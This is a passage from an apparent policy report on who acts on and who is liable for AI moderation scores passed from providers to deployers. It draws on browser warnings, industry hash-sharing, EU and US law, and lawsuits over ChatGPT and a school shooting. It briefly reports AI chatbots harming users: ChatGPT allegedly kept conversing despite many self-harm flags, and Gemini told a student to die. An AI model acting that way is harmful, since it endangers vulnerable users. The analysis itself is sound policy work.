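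How hard a warning is to ignore also affects whether people act on it. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which researchers sent 60 people fake shopping emails. Internet Explorer had a passive warning, which didn't interrupt the user, and an active one, which did. Of the people who saw the passive warning, 90% fell for the attack, compared with 45% of those who saw the active one. Nobody who saw Firefox's active warning fell for it. The experiment was small and the browsers are long out of date, but the difference between passive and active warnings was very large.

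A moderation score is even easier to ignore than a passive warning, because it arrives as a number in a block of data and an app works fine without reading it. Microsoft's default blocking is closer to the full-screen warning, because a deployer has to do something to get past it. To get deployers to respond to signals, a provider could similarly make them choose a response to each category before the app can go live, though some would click through that as well.

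Chrome also had something like a mandatory floor. Users couldn't click past certificate warnings for certain important sites, including PayPal and Google. Warnings that couldn't be bypassed made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's. The table leaves them out, so it understates how often the browsers kept people away from a page.

Deployers may act on warnings less often than the browser figures suggest, because they have less to lose from each mistake. A deployer that ignores a score mostly risks other people's safety, whereas someone who clicks past a malware warning mostly risks their own computer.

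### When companies warn each other

Lantern, a child-safety programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, is a more direct test of whether companies act on warnings. It lets companies share suspected abusers' account names and links, along with hashes, which are fingerprints that let a company recognise a copy of an image without receiving the original. Each recipient has to review these signals under its own policies before acting on them.

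Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives a rare figure for how often a recipient acted on warnings. One platform had noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling people to contact them under particular usernames on another platform. It sent those usernames to the other platform, which investigated and took action on 73.5% of them. These signals were better than a harm-detection score of 0.62 would be, because another company had already confirmed them and sent them to the only platform that could act on them.

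Take-up was less consistent across the whole programme. Of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024, 12 took part regularly enough to meet the Tech Coalition's definition of engagement. Ten reported what they had done with the signals, and five hadn't finished the set-up needed to see them. All of these companies had volunteered, and the application process checked that they had staff to review signals. Lack of capacity is therefore a more likely explanation than lack of motive, and the coalition cites differences in "operational readiness".

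A delay in connecting to Lantern can matter a great deal. One new participant compared old Lantern signals with recent activity on its service and found users discussing the sexual abuse of their own children. The signals had been in the database before the company could use them.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* shows that 23 of 31 companies met the engagement criteria in 2025. Yet reported actions fell from about 244,000 accounts, links and pieces of content in 2024 to about 77,000 in 2025, while new signals rose from about 296,000 to nearly a million. These figures don't show that recipients lost interest, and dividing actions by signals doesn't produce a response rate, because many signals match nothing on a given service, one signal can lead to several accounts, and companies that joined in 2024 may have been working through a backlog.

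Sometimes a recipient has the staff and the will to act on a signal but can't tell what it means. Three payment companies, Block, Western Union and PayPal, joined Lantern in a pilot, and getting them enough context to investigate was a continuing problem. Signals worked better when they included the date and amount of a confirmed payment. According to Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*, the pilot's 1,935 signals supported 108 investigations. A provider could likewise send the deployer a reason with each score, which might also help a teacher recognise Juliet.

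The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a similar database for terrorist material. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) reports about 2.4 million hashes and 39 members. When one member adds a hash, other members that find a match can have a person check it and then decide what to do under their own rules, so one site may remove a video that another keeps.

Not every member uses the database. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that have connected to it or are doing so, counting Meta, Facebook and Instagram separately. The seven companies that joined in 2025, including Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox, are not on the list. New members may need more time to connect. GIFCT also says the connected members focus mainly on material that users upload. The database may therefore be less useful to a company whose product writes text.

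What members do with a match is harder to learn, because the report's chapter on the database gives how many hashes are added, but not how many matches or removals follow. Members had given feedback on about 2% of the hashes, and the vast majority of that feedback agreed with the label. Members may rarely disagree, or those who do may leave the post up without giving feedback.

Recipients can reasonably disagree about what to remove. About three-quarters of the hashes labelled by behaviour concern the glorification of terrorism, and a video-sharing site might remove a clip that a service used by journalists or historians would keep. There is almost no room for such disagreement about known images of child abuse, so a recipient that leaves them up probably hasn't seen them or doesn't care enough to act.

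### Operators who never got the warning

Mastodon is part of the Fediverse, a social network made up of many connected servers, each with its own operator and rules. Thiel and DiResta (2023) studied how child abuse material spreads there in *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*. According to We Distribute's *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report*, an article by a long-time participant in the network, the researchers sampled about 325,000 posts from the 25 largest servers they could access. In two days they found 112 matches for known child abuse material and nearly 2,000 posts with hashtags that people use to trade it. These findings might seem to show recipients ignoring such images.

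But the 112 matches came from the researchers' own scan, so they aren't warnings that operators received and ignored. In most such cases, the first failure is probably that nobody on the server was looking. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* notes that volunteers typically moderate these servers, with few technical tools and few experts to help them. Systems such as PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for recognising known abuse images, were built for services with one central operator, so even a volunteer who cares a great deal about abuse could miss all of it.

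Larger companies have gaps too. In the Tech Coalition's 2025 survey, 13 of the 57 members that replied had no way of matching known abuse videos, down from 17 a year earlier, though some of them may not host video. Use of image classifiers grew much faster, from 13 members in 2022 to 41 in 2025. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how well members follow up on what their detectors find.

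AI deployers have easier access to detection than Mastodon's volunteers. A company that uses an OpenAI model can get moderation scores by changing a setting, but it still has to decide how to act on them, and its staff may be no better prepared than a volunteer to handle a message about suicide. Mastodon's operators need better detection, while the homework company is more likely to need a ready-made rule, a helpline for the right country and somebody to answer the phone.

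### One rule for every pupil

A browser user decides about one page at a time, and a Lantern participant investigates one account at a time. A deployer's most important decision usually comes much earlier, when a programmer either writes a rule for the scores or doesn't. After that, the app treats every pupil the same way. Bluesky is therefore the best comparison of those above, followed by the browser makers. Both browsers' developers built a strong response to Google's list once, so the hundreds of thousands of people who saw a phishing warning didn't have to devise their own.

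It also means a bad decision can last. If the homework company launches without a rule, it won't receive individual alerts that might prompt it to add one. Bluesky's users can report a rude post that the software missed, but a pupil in trouble is unlikely to report her own message as a moderation error. I expect small deployers to miss more than the companies in Lantern or GIFCT do, since those companies chose to join, had policies on the harm in question and mostly employ people to deal with it.

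The company can find out why staff don't act on flags by recording when somebody opened each flag, what they did, and, if they did nothing, why. If staff open a flag and dismiss it as a false alarm, such as a passage about *Romeo and Juliet*, that counts as disagreement, and a second person can check a sample of these dismissals. Flags that nobody opens point to a shortage of time or interest. If the number of unopened flags falls when the company assigns another person to them, the problem was time. If the company has known about the unopened flags for months and assigned nobody, the problem is probably a lack of interest.

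## Who is answerable when a flagged harm is not stopped?

Suppose our pupil really was in trouble. The classifier scored her message at 0.62, nobody helped her, and her parents want to know why. The provider says it sent a score, the homework company says it sells help with essays, and the school says no alert ever reached it. All three could be telling the truth, which would leave the parents with no idea whom to hold responsible.

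### Five ways to lose a warning

A warning can get lost at any point between the classifier and the person who could have helped.

| What went wrong | How it might happen in the homework app | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody requested the warning | The company never turned the scores on | The company, or the provider by turning them on for everyone |
| The warning never arrived | The check returned an error, or the alert went to a teacher who had left | Whoever ran the step that failed |
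| The recipient misunderstood it | A programmer took 0.62 to mean "probably fine" | The provider by explaining the score, or the company by testing it |
| The recipient ignored it | The alert sat unread in an inbox full of false alarms | The company or the school |
| The recipient responded badly | The app ended the conversation without showing a helpline number | The company |

The excuses get weaker further down the table. A company that never requested scores can truthfully say it didn't know the pupil was in danger, while one that left an alert unread can only say it was too busy to read it. If the law punishes only companies that knew about a danger, it treats a company that never requested scores more leniently than one that requested them but fell behind on reading the alerts.

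The provider and the company can also both fail. If the provider never explained its score and the company never tested it, each can fairly say the other could have prevented the mistake.

### Two cases inside one company

Two well-known disputes about flags concern ChatGPT, where OpenAI is both provider and deployer. They therefore can't settle how a separate provider and deployer should share the blame, but they are still a good test of the list because no warning had to pass between companies.

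Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, the system never ended a conversation or alerted his parents, and nobody at OpenAI stepped in. The complaint also says a photograph he sent on his last day scored zero for self-harm, which would be a failure of detection.

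OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. By then OpenAI had introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when a teenager seems to be in acute distress.

If the allegation is right, the warnings reached OpenAI's software but no rule passed them on to a person. The case would then belong in the second row of the table, even though the sender and the recipient were the same company. Running the old messages through a classifier now wouldn't prove what the system did at the time, so the parents will need OpenAI's own records. The case appears to be unresolved. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) described lawsuits linking chatbots to suicide as ongoing at the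 end of October.

In the other case, OpenAI flagged a user's account in June 2025. Eight months later the user, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother, and then five pupils and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the shooter's account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a report. It has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone who is planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. OpenAI says it would report the same account under the new criteria. The shooter had also opened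 a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, even though it has a system for catching banned users who return.

The victims' lawyers, by contrast, allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company overruled them, Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September also allege that Chris Lehane, who is responsible for public relations and policy, or someone under him made the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. The statement Bond quotes doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a report, so their written assessment would be important evidence.

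In both versions of events, the warning got through the first four rows of the table. It reached trained people, who took it seriously enough to ban the user, and the dispute is about whether they should have done more. The ban stopped her from using that account, but it did nothing to protect the people she later shot, who had no connection with ChatGPT. It may have made her harder to monitor, because OpenAI didn't link her second account to the first.

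Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly apologised for the failure to report the account, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). But the company is fighting the lawsuits. An injured girl's parents sued in March, as The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026), and seven more cases followed in April. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

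OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Proctor's *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers want any case heard in British Columbia. Days later, the province itself sued OpenAI in California. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The cases are still open.

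American law doesn't generally require anyone to warn the police about another person's plans, but there are exceptions for special relationships. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot company isn't obviously in the same position, but it isn't quite a stranger either if its staff have read the conversations and discussed calling the police.

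Putting detection and enforcement in one company makes it easier to know whom to sue, though it doesn't guarantee a good response. With the two separated, the pupil's parents would face at least two companies.

### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, each contribution may look too small or too innocent to justify blaming anyone. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980.

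Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh applied the idea to AI supply chains in 2023. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument. Each company sees the businesses it deals with directly and little beyond them, a limit that Cobbe and her co-authors call the "accountability horizon". As a result, neither the producer nor the deployer has both the knowledge and the control needed to make the whole system comply with the law. OpenAI can see that a message has scored 0.62 but not that the inbox is unread, and the school, which knows the teacher is on leave, cannot see the score.

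Cobbe, Veale and Singh would therefore assign duties according to who controls what, even where contracts assign them differently. A contract can make a company pay for a failure it has no power to prevent. If OpenAI's terms made the homework company responsible for every missed message, the company still couldn't retrain the classifier. And a clause requiring a school to read its alerts is useless if the app never sends any. This is a good reason to read the last column of the table as a list of duties.

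Control alone is still an incomplete test of who is answerable. OpenAI has control in one sense, because it could withhold any reply its model writes, but it can't tell whether the pupil is in trouble or writing for Juliet. Riegler and colleagues want the duty to assess a system to fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. They write about AI hacking tools, whose abilities depend heavily on the software built around the model, but the homework company is in a similar position. It writes the model's instructions, chooses the thresholds and knows its users are children.

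A company can also give up control deliberately. Once someone downloads gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI can't change what that copy does. If responsibility depended only on current control, OpenAI would owe almost nothing to anyone affected by that copy. It seems fairer to hold a company responsible for the choices it made while it still had control, including what it told people about the model's weaknesses.

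Assigning duties by role requires knowing who held each role, and news reports often leave this unclear. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models read the same incident records and name the provider and deployer. They measured the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.86–0.92 on providers but only 0.66–0.84 on deployers, so it was harder to tell who had put a system to use than who had made it.

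Sometimes an incident has no deployer, or its provider is unknown. In 2024, a student asked Google's Gemini for help with homework, and it told the student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded Google as the provider and listed no deployer, because the EU definition they follow excludes private users. When a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, Amazon was the deployer, but the robot's maker does not appear in the records.

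The main analysis covers 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US securities regulator. It excludes suppliers of components, such as the model inside another company's product. Including them added only 53 incidents. Component suppliers may rarely be involved in harm, but it is at least as likely that reporters name the app without learning whose model it uses.

The same companies have to tell investors about their material risks. When a company had provided the AI system involved in an incident, it had already disclosed that type of risk in its filings 58% of the time, compared with 24% when it had only deployed the system. Deployers may be worse at foreseeing AI risks, or may consider them too minor to disclose. A few large companies dominate the data, so the gap may partly reflect their disclosure habits. But it gives some reason to doubt that deployers fully understand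 the risks they take on.

### What the AI Act asks of each company

The EU's AI Act also divides duties between "providers" and "deployers", but it defines them differently from this report. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses a system "under its authority". The homework company sells an app under its own name, so it would be the provider of an AI system. It would therefore have a manufacturer's duties, which it may not expect if it thinks of itself as OpenAI's customer. A school that gives the app to its pupils would be the deployer, and OpenAI would be the provider of the general-purpose model inside the app.

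The most detailed duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate what pupils have learned or watch for cheating in tests. An app that helps with essays probably isn't high-risk, but it could be if it also grades them.

For a high-risk system, the Act deals with several of the ways in which a warning can get lost:

- **Information.** The system's provider must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and its foreseeable risks, so that the recipient can understand what it produces.
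- **Monitoring.** The provider must keep checking how the system performs after selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, watch for problems and assign competent people to oversee the system.
- **Logs.** The system must record events automatically, and each side must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Incident reports.** A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The provider must normally report it within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died.

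If our pupil's app were high-risk, an unread inbox would be hard to reconcile with the duty to assign competent people, and the logs should show whether an alert left the app. But none of these duties is in force yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but as Riegler and colleagues note, the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as education, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

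Different rules already apply to general-purpose models. Their makers must give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its availability.

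The rules for general-purpose models may still not cover the signals themselves, because a classifier that only sorts content into 13 categories probably isn't a general-purpose model. This part of the Act doesn't clearly require the classifier's maker to publish a false positive rate, although the deployer needs that figure to set a threshold.

### When a warning counts as knowledge

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, a company that stores its users' posts isn't liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must act quickly or lose that protection. Anyone can send the company a notice, which counts as knowledge if it is specific enough for a careful company to recognise that a post is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

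If a reader tells a newspaper in Dublin that a particular comment threatens to burn down a named family's house, the newspaper knows about the comment. If a classifier had scored the comment 0.9 for violence and nobody had looked, it would be much less clear whether the newspaper knew. A score alone gives no reason and may be wrong, and the Act doesn't set a threshold above which a score counts as knowledge. Once a moderator had read the comment, the newspaper probably would know. The newspaper doesn't lose its protection merely by searching for illegal comments, so it needn't avoid classifiers for that reason.

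The notice rule would do little for our pupil, because it isn't illegal to say that you don't see the point of being here, and no user posted the chatbot's reply.

Another rule in the same Act is closer to the Tumbler Ridge case. A company that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it learns anything that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life, including one that is likely to happen. Suspicion is a lower bar than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI looked for. The rule wouldn't have covered an account and a shooting in Canada, and it's arguable whether a chatbot company "hosts" what people type to it. But it shows that lawmakers can require a report without leaving the threshold entirely to the company.

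American law gives more protection to companies that host other people's words. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a website generally isn't liable for what its users post. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that this holds even after someone complains about a post. So an American newspaper that ignored a score of 0.9 on a reader's comment usually wouldn't be liable for the comment.

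The homework company is more exposed to liability because its model writes the replies. Hilbert argues that Section 230 is irrelevant when a language model generates its own output. He also cites a California judge who held that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not about how to design a product. On that view, failing to connect a self-harm score to any action looks like a design decision.

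California has gone furthest in treating developers who receive a signal as knowing what it indicates, though the signal concerns age rather than harm. Its law AB 1043, enacted in 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup. They must then offer app developers a signal placing the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Developers must request this signal when a user downloads and launches their app. Once they receive it, the law treats them as actually knowing the user's age range on every platform where the app runs. A developer with clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong must use that information instead. Penalties run up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

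Under AB 1043, the homework company has to request the signal, so it can't claim that it never asked. It also can't claim that it never looked at the answer. This makes it harder for the company to avoid other laws that apply only to companies that know they are dealing with a child, such as the federal rules on collecting data from under-13s.

Copying this directly for harm scores would be a mistake, because a parent or user declares an age bracket, whereas a self-harm score is a guess about a single message. In the earlier example, only about one alert in 23 was real, so a law that treated each alert as knowledge that a pupil was suicidal would nearly always be wrong. A more sensible rule would treat a high score as knowledge that a message needs checking, and require the company to check it or show the pupil a helpline number.

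Another California law, SB 243, already requires something like the second response. Since January 2026, operators of "companion chatbots" have had to maintain a procedure for conversations about suicide that includes referring users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue. The duty falls on the operator, regardless of who supplied the model or the score. The law excludes several kinds of chatbot built for practical tasks, and a homework app may well be exempt for that reason, even though a pupil in trouble might confide in it.

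### Paying for a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. That harm can include medically recognised damage to psychological health.

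Several of its provisions fit signals unusually well. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the needs of the people it is meant for, here children. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a self-harm classifier's mainly is, the court must also consider any failure to do so. A company can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update under its control, so a new version of the classifier that began to miss messages from pupils in trouble could be defective even if the launch version had worked well.

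The directive also covers makers of components, including digital services that a product needs for one of its functions. If the homework app can't send an alert without OpenAI's score, the moderation service arguably qualifies. But OpenAI would have a defence if the defect lay in the design of the finished app. If the score was accurate and the homework company had no rule for acting on it, the parents would have a claim against the homework company. If the classifier gave a low score to a plain statement of suicidal intent, they might have a claim against both companies. OpenAI could also argue that a score is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product, though that seems a poor description of a classifier that runs each time a pupil sends a message.

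When more than one company is liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies then have to divide the cost among themselves, and no contract can take away the injured person's claim. This partly solves the problem of many hands for the parents, who no longer have to work out each company's share before being paid.

The parents may also get help with proof. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Hilbert proposes a similar presumption for the United States, because a family can't realistically find the one decision that caused a bad reply in a model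 with billions of parameters. A separate difficulty is that a court can't order a company to hand over logs it never kept.

### Should a company that only supplies signals be liable?

A company that makes smoke alarms isn't responsible for a landlord who takes out the battery. The same reasoning supports letting a provider supply an accurate score, explain it and leave the rest to the deployer. The provider can't see the school's inbox or phone the pupil's parents. If it had to answer for every decision its customers made, it would have to approve their rules and perhaps read their users' messages, and the customers would lose the freedom they were supposed to have. It might also stop offering the scores.

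Hilbert's account of responsibility partly supports this. He traces an AI system's behaviour to the choices people made in setting its goal and in training, deploying and using it. Each party's share of responsibility depends on how specific its choice was and how foreseeable the harm was. If a deployer removes safety features, Hilbert would assign less liability to the developer and more to the deployer. By this reasoning, a homework company that switched off alerts to save its staff work would deserve most of the blame.

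A supplier might add that nobody can build a perfect classifier, and Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a version of this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a language model can produce any text, a filter can block all forbidden text and allow everything else only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rules. For some rules, such as a ban on false statements in arithmetic, no such algorithm exists. But the proof doesn't set a minimum average error rate, so it doesn't excuse a classifier that misses half of what it should catch. Amer and colleagues argue that people remain responsible even though perfection is impossible. They want rules to state which errors are tolerable, how often and under what conditions of use. A provider could reasonably be held liable for exceeding a published error rate, but not for every error.

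The smoke alarm analogy also supports holding the provider responsible. The maker is responsible if the alarm stays silent in a fire, or if the manual doesn't explain which beep means smoke and which means a low battery. An AI provider chooses the categories, trains the classifier, writes the documentation and sometimes sets the threshold, so a deployer can't correct most of the provider's mistakes.

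Unlike most alarm makers, a provider may also be able to see that its warnings aren't working. If the homework company sends OpenAI a safety identifier with each request, OpenAI could notice that one user's messages have scored above 0.9 for self-harm every night for three weeks. It can't tell whether anybody has responded, but it could ask. A provider that could easily have noticed such a pattern has a weaker claim to be just a supplier than one whose classifier runs on the customer's computers.

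American courts have already refused to dismiss some suppliers from lawsuits at an early stage. One lawsuit concerned a 14-year-old's suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Google had no direct part in deploying the chatbot, as Hilbert points out, but it remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true.

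A dispute about job applications is closer to the sale of scores. Workday sells software that screens applicants for employers, and one applicant sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination. In 2024 a federal judge let the case continue, partly because the software had allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, so the employers had delegated some of the decision to it. The ruling, which came before any trial, concerned whether Workday had acted as the employers' agent, although Hilbert presents the case as one in which a company answers for its AI as its agent.

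If other courts follow that reasoning, a provider's liability will depend largely on how close its signal comes to a decision. A provider that returns a score of 0.62 and explains what it means leaves the decision to someone else. One that returns "flagged: true" makes part of the decision, and one that recommends an action, as Tuteliq does, makes more of it.

The arguments for exempting suppliers hold only if the company supplies nothing but signals. Hive does this when it scores images that other people have posted on Bluesky. OpenAI, however, supplies the homework app with both a self-harm score and the model that answers the pupil. If the model encouraged her to hurt herself, it would be strange to excuse OpenAI because a separate classifier had correctly flagged the answer. The flag would be evidence that OpenAI had the means to recognise the danger.

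A limited exemption seems fairest for a supplier that only provides signals. The supplier should still answer for a classifier that performs worse than it claims, documentation that leaves customers unable to interpret a score, and changes it makes without warning. The exemption should cover cases where a customer receives a sound, well-explained score and does nothing, unless the supplier has good reason to know that this keeps happening and that people are likely to get hurt.

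Even so, the company most at fault may have no money, since a small education company could go bankrupt long before a trial. If each company paid only its own share, the parents would lose whatever the homework company owed them. The European directive puts that risk on the other liable companies, so a provider responsible for a tenth of the harm could have to pay for all of it. That is hard on the provider, but unlike the pupil and her parents, it can buy insurance, refuse to supply customers that take no precautions, or spread the cost over everyone who uses its models.

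## What does the split reward each side for doing?

The homework company decides how much effort to put into handling flags, and its provider decides how many to send, long before anyone is hurt and a court divides the damages between them. Neither bears all the losses its mistakes cause, so each can make a choice that benefits it financially but harms other people.

### Whose costs count

Suppose the homework app has a message board, and somebody posts what may be a threat to a classmate. Removing a harmless post costs the company 10, mostly in complaints and lost customers. Leaving a harmful one up costs the company 5, and costs the classmate, her family and her school another 45. Under the cost rule, the company does best with a threshold of 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67. If it counted everybody's costs, it would choose 10/(10 + 50), or 0.17.

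Suppose a post has a 40% chance of being a real threat. The company loses 6 on average if it removes the post and 2 if it leaves the post up, so it leaves the post up and saves 4. The people outside the company lose 18.

A more accurate classifier would narrow the problem, because fewer posts would score between the two thresholds. But the company also has to decide whether to use a classifier at all. If writing a rule and reading the flags costs the company 1,000 a year and stops 100 threats, the company saves only 500 from the stopped threats and loses 500 overall, even though everyone together saves 5,000.

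The conflict can also make a deployer too strict. Suppose a school district bought the app, so a pupil can't switch to another one. A wrong block does 1 unit of harm to the company and 9 to the pupil, while a miss does 5 to the company and none to anyone else. The company's threshold is then 0.17, but counting the harm to the pupil would raise it to 0.67, so the company blocks far too much. In both cases, the company neglects the people who can't complain, leave or sue.

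Combining detection and enforcement in one company doesn't remove the conflict. Meta runs its own checks on advertisers. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Reuters obtained internal documents in which Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $16 billion. Stricter enforcement could therefore have been very expensive for Meta, while most of the benefit would have gone to the people the ads cheated, though the projection doesn't prove that Meta left the ads up for the money.

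### Reasons not to ask for a score

Since the law can treat an ignored flag more harshly than a missing one, a deployer may prefer not to ask for flags. Suppose the homework app receives 100 harmful messages a year. Each miss costs the company 5, and a court adds 20 if the company had a flag and ignored it. Without flags, the company misses all 100 messages and pays 500. With flags, its small staff deals with 60 and leaves 40 unread, so the company pays 40 × 25, or 1,000, twice as much as when it dealt with none.

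It is hard to find out how many companies avoid signals for this reason, since a company that prefers not to know has little reason to write that down. US federal law makes this possible for child abuse material, because it requires companies to report suspected abuse once they become aware of it but doesn't require them to search for it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, a national system run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 2,000 registered companies, of which just over 300 filed a report that year. Only 78 companies use NCMEC's own list of hashes of known images. Many of the companies that filed no reports may have nothing to find, and some companies may use other hash lists, so these numbers don't show how many chose not to look.

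A company can also look for harm but avoid keeping the details. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC said that a representative of Amazon's AI division had described its systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. Such a design can have innocent reasons, since Amazon was scanning images from the public web to train its models, and keeping less data can protect privacy. But Amazon later found web addresses for some of the images it had confirmed as abuse, so at least some of the missing information was recoverable.

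Avoiding knowledge is also risky, because American courts sometimes treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, and a jury might think badly of a company that declined free self-harm scores for an app used by children. The incentive to avoid knowledge is strongest for a deployer that expects few lawsuits and has nobody to read the flags, which probably describes many small deployers.

### Why a detector may flag too much

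The provider's position is nearly the reverse. OpenAI doesn't pay the teacher who opens a false alarm, but a missed message could bring it bad press. If a false flag does the provider 1 unit of harm and a miss does it 9, its own best threshold for flagging is 10%. If the teacher's time adds 20 units to each false flag and the harm to the pupil adds 40 to each miss, the threshold should be 21/(21 + 49), or 30%.

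*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when a penalty strengthens this tendency. In the model, a bank watches for money laundering and sends reports to the government, which decides what to investigate. The government fines the bank only if it later proves that a transfer the bank didn't report was laundering, so a false report brings no fine. The bank is never certain about a transfer, and a short report can't convey everything it knows about the customer.

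In an invented example, one transfer in ten is laundering, and monitoring a transfer gives the bank a signal that is right 90% of the time. A transfer that looks suspicious then has a 50% chance of being laundering, and one that looks clean has about a 1.2% chance. Monitoring a transfer costs the bank 1, and filing a report costs another 1. The government catches 2% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report.

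If the bank doesn't report a transfer that looks clean, its expected penalty is 0.012 × 0.02 × the fine. Once the fine exceeds about 4,100, the expected penalty is more than the cost of a report, so the bank reports clean-looking transfers too. If the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all.

| Fine | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering |
|---|---|---|
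| Below about 660 | Doesn't monitor, so it has nothing to report | No reports |
| About 660 to 4,100 | Reports only transfers that look suspicious | 50% |
| Above about 4,100 | Reports everything | 10% |

When fines are highest, the bank does all the monitoring, but the government learns nothing from its reports because they no longer distinguish one transfer from another. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". As fines increase, prosecutions first rise, then fall back to the level they would be at if banks reported nothing.

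Fines should therefore be lower when laundering is more harmful. A government that takes the harm more seriously investigates more, which already makes it riskier for the bank not to report. Raising the fine as well can push the bank into reporting everything.

Takáts compared the model with American figures. Suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose steeply, yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. The government unit that receives the reports worried that banks were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and the data on fines are patchy.

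Pressure to report doesn't always dilute the reports. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied Italian banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This may be partly because an inspector can examine how a bank decides what is suspicious, whereas a fine only punishes failures to report.

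### A million reports and 4,376 confirmed images

The CyberTipline has the same division of labour as Takáts's banks. Companies detect suspected abuse, NCMEC sorts the reports, and the police investigate. A company can face a fine if it knowingly fails to report, but it loses very little by filing an unnecessary report.

At a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, state officials described many of Meta's reports as "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the company's over-reporting. His explanation is Takáts's mechanism as described by a company subject to it, but Meta was defending itself and it was convenient to blame the law.

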